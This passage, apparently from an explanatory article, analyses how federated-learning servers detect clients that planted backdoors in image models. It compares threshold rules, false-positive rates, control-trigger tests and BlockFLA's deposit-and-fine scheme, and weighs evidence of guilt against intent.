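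Rare classes may not explain why the server rejects some honest clients' updates more often than others. In a test with a concentration of 0.3, it rejected five honest clients' updates 83% of the time, compared with 19% for the others. The five clients' mixes of classes were no more uneven than average, since their most common class made up 43.3% of their data, compared with 45.9% for clients overall. They might have had unusual pictures within each class or an unusual combination of classes, which these averages wouldn't show. The paper suggests setting a separate threshold for each client, which could spare clients who are always unusual but might also help an attacker who was malicious from the start.

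None of these methods can check, as FLForensics does with its misclassified input, whether an unusual client makes the model worse on marked dogs. They can only narrow the comparison to layers or parameters on which honest clients should agree. Several are also designed to flag at least one client in every round. FedCPA always excludes its lowest-scoring client, BOD rejects most clients if its published rule is taken literally, and AlignIns would remove many clients because of ordinary variation. A flag from any of these methods is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

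### A majority in every round

Methods that compare clients with each other rely on honest clients as the baseline. If attackers outnumber them and send similar updates, the honest clients become the outliers. This can happen in a round even when most clients overall are honest, because the server sees only the clients it samples. Suppose it picks ten of 100 clients at random in each of 200 rounds. The table shows how many of those rounds would include at least five attackers, and so have no honest majority.

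| Attackers among the 100 clients | Expected rounds without an honest majority |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 5 |
| 30 | 28 |

With 30 attackers, about one round in seven would lack an honest majority, even though 70% of the clients were honest. A few such rounds may be enough to plant a backdoor, and they can also put attackers' updates into the records that the server uses to judge later rounds.

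Two of the methods reduce this risk by using information from outside the round. FedCPA compares each client with the previous global model as well as with the other clients. Removing that comparison with the global model raised the backdoor's success rate from 12.5% to 24.1% in Han and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. FedMAST compares updates with a history of earlier rounds and leaves suspicious rounds out of that history. But its main tests began with a history of 50 attack-free rounds, which a real server might not have. In a test without that history, one attacker per round was active from the start. FedMAST accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds, and the backdoor succeeded about 20% of the time. FedMAST then rejected the other 98 malicious updates.

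## Deciding whom to accuse

Some client always ranks first, even if nobody attacked. The investigator therefore needs a rule for how far down the ranking to go when listing suspects, and then has to decide what action against a client being listed justifies.

### Where to cut the ranking

Desai and colleagues' verifier assumes how many attackers there are and accuses that many clients from the top of the ranking. If the number is wrong, even a perfect ranking leads to wrong accusations or missed attackers. In BlockFLA's large IID run, the ten attackers took the first ten places. Assuming five attackers would have missed five of them, and assuming 20 would have accused ten honest clients as well.

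The number of attackers is hard to guess. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) divides earlier research into studies where an attacker takes over fewer than 1% of genuine clients and studies where an attacker adds fake clients that make up more than 10% of the total. With 1,000 clients, that means fewer than ten attackers or more than 100. An investigator who assumes 100 when there are ten will accuse at least 90 honest clients.

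Accusing every client above the largest gap between scores avoids the guess. In BlockFLA's small non-IID run, the attacker's score of 0.78 was 0.11 above the next one, which was 0.02 above the third. But wide gaps tend to occur at the ends of a ranking by chance. If ten honest clients' scores are normally distributed, the top two are on average 0.54 standard deviations apart and the middle two 0.25. The rule would therefore often accuse one or two clients when nobody had attacked.

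Another option is to accuse every client that scores a certain number of standard deviations above the average. Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, use this rule in CustodianFL, a defence that works during training and scores clients by how far their models are from the previous global model. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of flagging an honest client is

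$$P(\text{score} > \mu + \lambda\sigma) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda^2/2}$$

The bound is 2.7% for $\lambda = 2$ and 0.15% for $\lambda = 3$. But attackers' scores raise the average and the standard deviation, which can hide the attackers. Among ten clients, no score can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the average, so a limit of three would never flag anyone. If two attackers share the top score, neither can be more than 1.9 standard deviations above the average. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) deals with a similar problem by removing the most obvious outliers and recalculating, which makes less obvious attackers stand out in the next pass.

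Suppose three attackers score 2.0, 1.9 and 1.2, and seven honest clients score 1.4, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the three attackers had behaved honestly, they would have scored 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7. The table shows whom each rule would accuse in the two cases. The last row uses a threshold from control runs, which the next subsection explains.

| Rule | Three attackers | No attackers |
|---|---|---|
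| Top one | 1 attacker | 1 honest client |
| Top three | 2 attackers, 1 honest client | 3 honest clients |
| Top five | 3 attackers, 2 honest clients | 5 honest clients |
| Above the largest gap | 2 attackers | 1 honest client |
| Over 2 standard deviations above average | Nobody | 1 honest client |
| Above a control threshold of 1.5 | 2 attackers | Nobody |

The standard-deviation rule gets both cases wrong. When attackers are present, their scores raise its limit to 2.09, which is above all of their scores, so it misses every attacker. Without them, the limit falls to 1.35, which is below the highest honest score, so it accuses at least one honest client.

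Even FLForensics, which sets its threshold from the data, always accuses someone once it has a candidate cluster. Some methods therefore check first whether there was an attack. CustodianFL looks for outliers only if some client's model differs sharply from the previous global model or from the client's own earlier one. *TrustFed* (2023) assigns a probability to every combination of honest and malicious clients, including the one with no malicious clients, and audits clients only when one combination becomes likely enough. The number of combinations grows from 32 for five clients to about $10^{30}$ for 100, which is too many to list. BlockFLA's verifier starts with a working trigger, which is good evidence of an attack but doesn't show how many clients took part.

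In *ByMI* (2024), Qian, Wang and colleagues choose a threshold that limits the expected share of accusations that are false. They split each machine's data in two and combine the results into a score that, for an honest machine, is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of scores below −2 is therefore an estimate of how many honest machines score above 2. If 30 machines score above 2 and three score below −2, about three of the 30 are probably honest, so about 10% of the accusations would be false. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) controls the same share in networks without a central server, and also limits the number of honest machines accused when there are few attackers.

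This is the guarantee an accused client would care about most, but it is hard to apply here. BlockFLA's contribution score is never negative, so an investigator would need a signed score. ByMI also assumes IID data spread evenly over the machines. With uneven data, honest clients with many examples of the target class could make the positive scores outweigh the negative ones, and the method would underestimate the false accusations.

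### Control runs with triggers nobody planted

A verifier could also measure how high clients score on backdoors that don't exist, though nobody seems to have tested this on federated backdoors. The verifier would invent 99 patterns, such as a small circle or a striped square. For each pattern, it would add the pattern to the same dog pictures, label the pictures as horses, and repeat the ranking on the same log, so no client would have to train again.

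The verifier would then note the highest score in each of the 99 control runs and accuse only clients whose score with the real trigger is above the fifth highest of these. If honest clients' scores on the real trigger behave like scores on the invented triggers, the chance of accusing any honest client would be about 5%. This follows the logic of a permutation test, which *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) applies to detect whether a system uses certain information. The test rearranges labels that wouldn't matter if there were no effect, and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one.

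Comparing each client with its own control scores would help with uneven data. An honest client with 1,500 horse pictures would probably score high on every pattern, so a high score on the plus sign would be weak evidence of an attack. An attacker should score higher on the plus sign than on the control patterns. With 99 controls, an honest client's plus-sign score would exceed all of its control scores about 1% of the time, so the verifier should still expect about one false accusation among 100 honest clients.

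In the control runs, the loss on an invented trigger falls only by chance, so BlockFLA's filter would select different rounds than it does for the real trigger. Using the real trigger's rounds in every run would make the scores easier to compare. An invented pattern that resembles the plus sign might also activate the real backdoor, which would raise the threshold and make the attacker harder to accuse. Running 99 controls with 1,000 pictures each would need up to 20 million single-picture gradients, about four times as many as the clients' own training needs. Using 100 pictures per run would reduce this to 2 million.

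### When attackers are rare

The earlier warning about rare attackers applies even to very accurate detectors. *FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average true positive rate (recall) of 96.88% and an average false positive rate of 2.67% for its method, which judges updates during training. The averages cover 57 tests on non-IID data, 24 with backdoors and the rest with attacks that damage the model in general. The table applies these rates to 1,000 clients, assuming one decision per client.

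| Attackers | Attackers flagged | Honest clients flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 26.7 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 9.7 | 26.4 | 27% |
| 100 | 96.9 | 24.0 | 80% |
| 200 | 193.8 | 21.4 | 90% |

With ten attackers, nearly three-quarters of the flagged clients are honest. Zhang and colleagues tested with 10–40% attackers, the range where such a detector looks best. Large, well-protected systems, such as those that train phone keyboards, are more likely to resemble the first or second row of the table.

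The false positive rate may also be higher when there are no attackers. In that case, FLTracer flagged 8% of honest clients on non-IID data and 4.5% on IID data. It examines four features of each update and flags the client if any one of them looks abnormal, so its false positive rate is nearly the sum of the rates for the four features. On the non-IID data, each feature alone flagged between 1.7% and 3.3% of clients. At a false positive rate of 8%, precision with ten attackers among 1,000 clients would fall to 11%.

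FLTracer's flags apply only to the current round, so a flagged client can take part in the next one. This limits the harm to honest clients, but an investigator can't treat a single flag as an accusation. If an honest client joins 20 rounds and has a 2.67% chance of a false flag in each, it has a 42% chance of at least one. Requiring three flags before accusing a client would cut the chance of a false accusation to about 1.5% if the errors were independent. They may not be, since FedMAST repeatedly rejected the same few honest clients.

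### Comparing a client with its own past

For backdoors, FLTracer checks whether a client has changed, which is meant to avoid these repeated errors. In image networks, it measures how unusual each of a client's filters, which pick out visual features, is compared with other clients' filters in the same round. It then compares the resulting pattern with the round's median pattern. FLTracer flags a client with an extreme mismatch in even one layer, but treats a client with a milder mismatch, such as one that grows in deeper layers, only as a candidate.

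For each candidate, FLTracer compares the new pattern with an average of the client's earlier ones. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, to predict how far apart the two should be. The prediction accounts for the client's previous update and the global model, and the server fits it separately for each client using three rounds of records.

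Suppose an honest client with mostly horse pictures is usually 5.0 away from the round's typical pattern, and another client is usually 1.0 away. In the latest round, their distances are 5.1 and 3.0. The honest client's distance has barely changed, but the other's has tripled, as it might if that client had just started training on marked dogs. The honest client would still look more suspicious if we compared the two clients with each other, so we can find the one that changed only by comparing each client with its own past.

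This works only if the attacker has previously behaved honestly. In most of Zhang and colleagues' backdoor tests, the attackers did so until the model had converged, usually at round 200 on CIFAR-10. When attackers began in the first round, the researchers treated all candidates as malicious, which removes the protection for unusual honest clients. The backdoor then succeeded only 14% of the time, partly because it is hard to plant one in an untrained model.

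Honest clients can change too. FLTracer updates its predictions to follow gradual changes, and it stopped a backdoor on driving images while the clients' data shifted from daytime to dusk to night. Zhang and colleagues accept that they will exclude some honest clients whose data change abruptly, which could include a hospital that replaces its scanner.

The evidence that the historical comparison reduces false positives is mixed. Removing the comparison raised the false positive rate from 6.8% to 14.7% against one sophisticated backdoor attack, but lowered it from 2.3% to 0.8% against a simpler one. The comparison may have added false positives against the simpler attack because one sign of an attack is an average difference above zero between the actual and predicted distances, which random errors alone would produce about half the time. When each client had only one class of pictures, the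 full method caught 94% of attackers and flagged 7.7% of honest clients.

### BlockFLA's deposits and fines

In BlockFLA, every client pays a deposit on the public blockchain before training and gets it back when the model has converged, along with a reward for honest participation. If one client accuses another and the system confirms the breach, the system shares the accused client's deposit among the remaining clients. If the system doesn't confirm the breach, the accuser loses its own deposit.

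Penalizing failed accusations discourages frivolous claims, but also justified ones. Suppose 100 clients have paid equal deposits and the system divides a forfeited deposit equally among the other 99. A successful accuser gains about 1% of a deposit, while an unsuccessful one loses a whole deposit, so accusing someone pays only if the chance of success is above 99%. An accuser who is 90% sure will lose about 9% of a deposit on average, even though a correct accusation benefits everybody. The accuser must also take this risk before seeing the suspect's log, because BlockFLA provides access to it only after the accusation.

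Once the accuser has the log, they run the detection algorithm themselves. This is a conflict of interest, because an accuser who could lose a deposit could try different values of κ or different assumed numbers of attackers until the suspect appears on the list. The rules should fix these settings in advance, and someone with no money at stake should run the algorithm.

Both kinds of detection error hurt honest participants. An honest client pays if the detector wrongly confirms an accusation, and an honest accuser pays if the detector misses a guilty client, who then keeps its deposit and reward. In BlockFLA's large non-IID run, fining the top ten clients would have taken deposits from six honest clients and given a share to each of the six attackers who escaped.

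A fine deters attacks only to the extent that attacking raises a client's chance of paying it. In that run, four of ten attackers (40%) would have paid, compared with six of 90 honest clients (about 7%), so attacking would have raised a client's expected fine by only about a third of a deposit. A system could compensate by demanding larger deposits, but wrongly accused clients would then lose more, and honest clients with unusual data might stay out. Desai and colleagues conclude that the penalties are an efficient deterrent, but they measured the system's speed and the detector's accuracy, not whether fines changed anyone's behaviour.

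Another problem is that BlockFLA returns the deposits when training ends, but a backdoor may not be discovered until later. To fine anyone then, it would have to hold the deposits for months or years, or have another way to collect the money.

### Why a guilty client can rank low

A client with a low rank may still be malicious. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that a malicious client can attack only when the server selects it. If the server picks ten of 1,000 clients at random in each of 200 rounds, a client takes part twice on average, and about 13% never take part. An attacker selected only twice may leave little evidence, especially if the backdoor loss rose in one of those rounds and BlockFLA's filter discarded that round.

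Attackers can also split the change among several clients. Suppose honest clients typically have a norm of 0.5 on the backdoor parameters, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single attacker that adds a change of 0.6 in an unrelated direction has a norm of $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.6^2}$, or 0.78, which is 2.8 standard deviations above the typical value. If ten attackers each add 0.06 in that direction, the total change is the same, but each has a norm of only 0.504, so their scores are practically indistinguishable from honest ones. If each attacker also trains on a different piece of the trigger, as in some of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a verifier that tests only the complete trigger may measure each attacker's contribution poorly.

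Clipping also makes updates more alike. The verifier can avoid this problem by using the unclipped updates if the log contains them, but not if clients clip updates before sending them.

### Contribution and intent

Even a correct ranking shows only which updates strengthened the backdoor, not who intended it. Jia and colleagues point out that a malicious client may be a fake one the attacker added or a genuine one the attacker took over. Mozaffari and colleagues describe attackers taking over real devices through malware, social engineering or software flaws, and suggest that attackers could rent hijacked cameras and routers from existing botnets. The owner of a hijacked device may not know about the attack.

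BlockFLA's fines deter attackers who create fake clients more than those who hijack genuine ones. Creating 100 fake clients means paying 100 deposits, which makes a cheap attack expensive, but an attacker who hijacks 100 genuine clients risks their owners' deposits. The fine then punishes the victims and does little to deter the attacker, although it may encourage owners to secure their devices.

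A client might also train on bad data without being hijacked. Suppose a company downloads dog pictures that someone else has marked and mislabelled. Its updates would strengthen the backdoor just as a deliberate attacker's would, so it would deserve a high contribution score. Whether the company was careless depends instead on where it got the data and what checks it made.

The server can also be at fault. Mohammed and colleagues warn that a compromised server could change clients' weights in the average, send different models to different clients, or work with some clients to plant a backdoor. BlockFLA's hash identifies the update a client sent but not the model it received. If the server secretly gave one client an altered model, that client's honest training could produce a strange update. Recording a hash of the model each client received, signed by both the client and the server, would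 make such tampering easier to prove.

Someone investigating intent would have to look beyond the updates. Marked dogs in a client's dataset would show how the backdoor entered its training, and the files' history might show who put them there. Malware or an unexplained login would suggest hijacking. Several clients running on one computer would suggest they were fake. A sudden change in a client's updates, of the kind FLTracer looks for, could help date a break-in, but an owner who decided to attack that day would produce the same change. Checking a client's data also gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect, so the ranking should at least narrow down whose data to check.

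### Matching the response to the evidence

The probability needed to justify a response depends on what a mistake would cost. If acting against a guilty client prevents a harm $B$ and acting against an honest one causes a harm $H$, the action is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that the client is guilty satisfies

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

Leaving a client out for one round does little harm if the client is honest and may prevent a lot of damage if it isn't. With $H = 1$ and $B = 9$, a probability of guilt above 10% is enough. A fine after training seriously harms an honest client and no longer protects the model, so the values might be $H = 9$ and $B = 1$, which would require a probability above 90%. At FLTracer's average rates, with ten attackers among 1,000 clients, a flagged client has a 27% chance of being guilty. That would be high enough to leave the client out for a round but far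 too low to fine it.

| Response | Evidence that might justify it | Harm to an honest client |
|---|---|---|
| Review | A high contribution score | Time and some privacy |
| Lower weight | Flags in one or more rounds | Its data count for less |
| Exclusion | A high signed score over many rounds, well above the controls | Its data no longer count |
| Fine | The same, confirmed independently, with evidence of intent | Money and reputation |

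Defences already use some of the milder responses. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) lowers a client's weight for several rounds if the loss it reports changes abnormally, and FedSurrogate replaces only certain layers of a flagged client's model. Both responses are easy to reverse. After ranking the clients, an investigator could similarly retrain the model without the top-ranked ones before deciding whether to penalise any of them. If the backdoor disappears, the users are safe, but the excluded clients may still include an honest one.

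An accused client should be able to challenge the evidence before it is fined. It would need to know the trigger, the value of κ, which rounds counted and the control scores. A second investigator should also be able to reproduce the ranking from the log. CustodianFL uses zero-knowledge proofs to let clients check that the server applied its detection rule correctly. A similar proof could show an accused client that nobody had tampered with the calculation, but the client could still argue that its high score came from unusual data.
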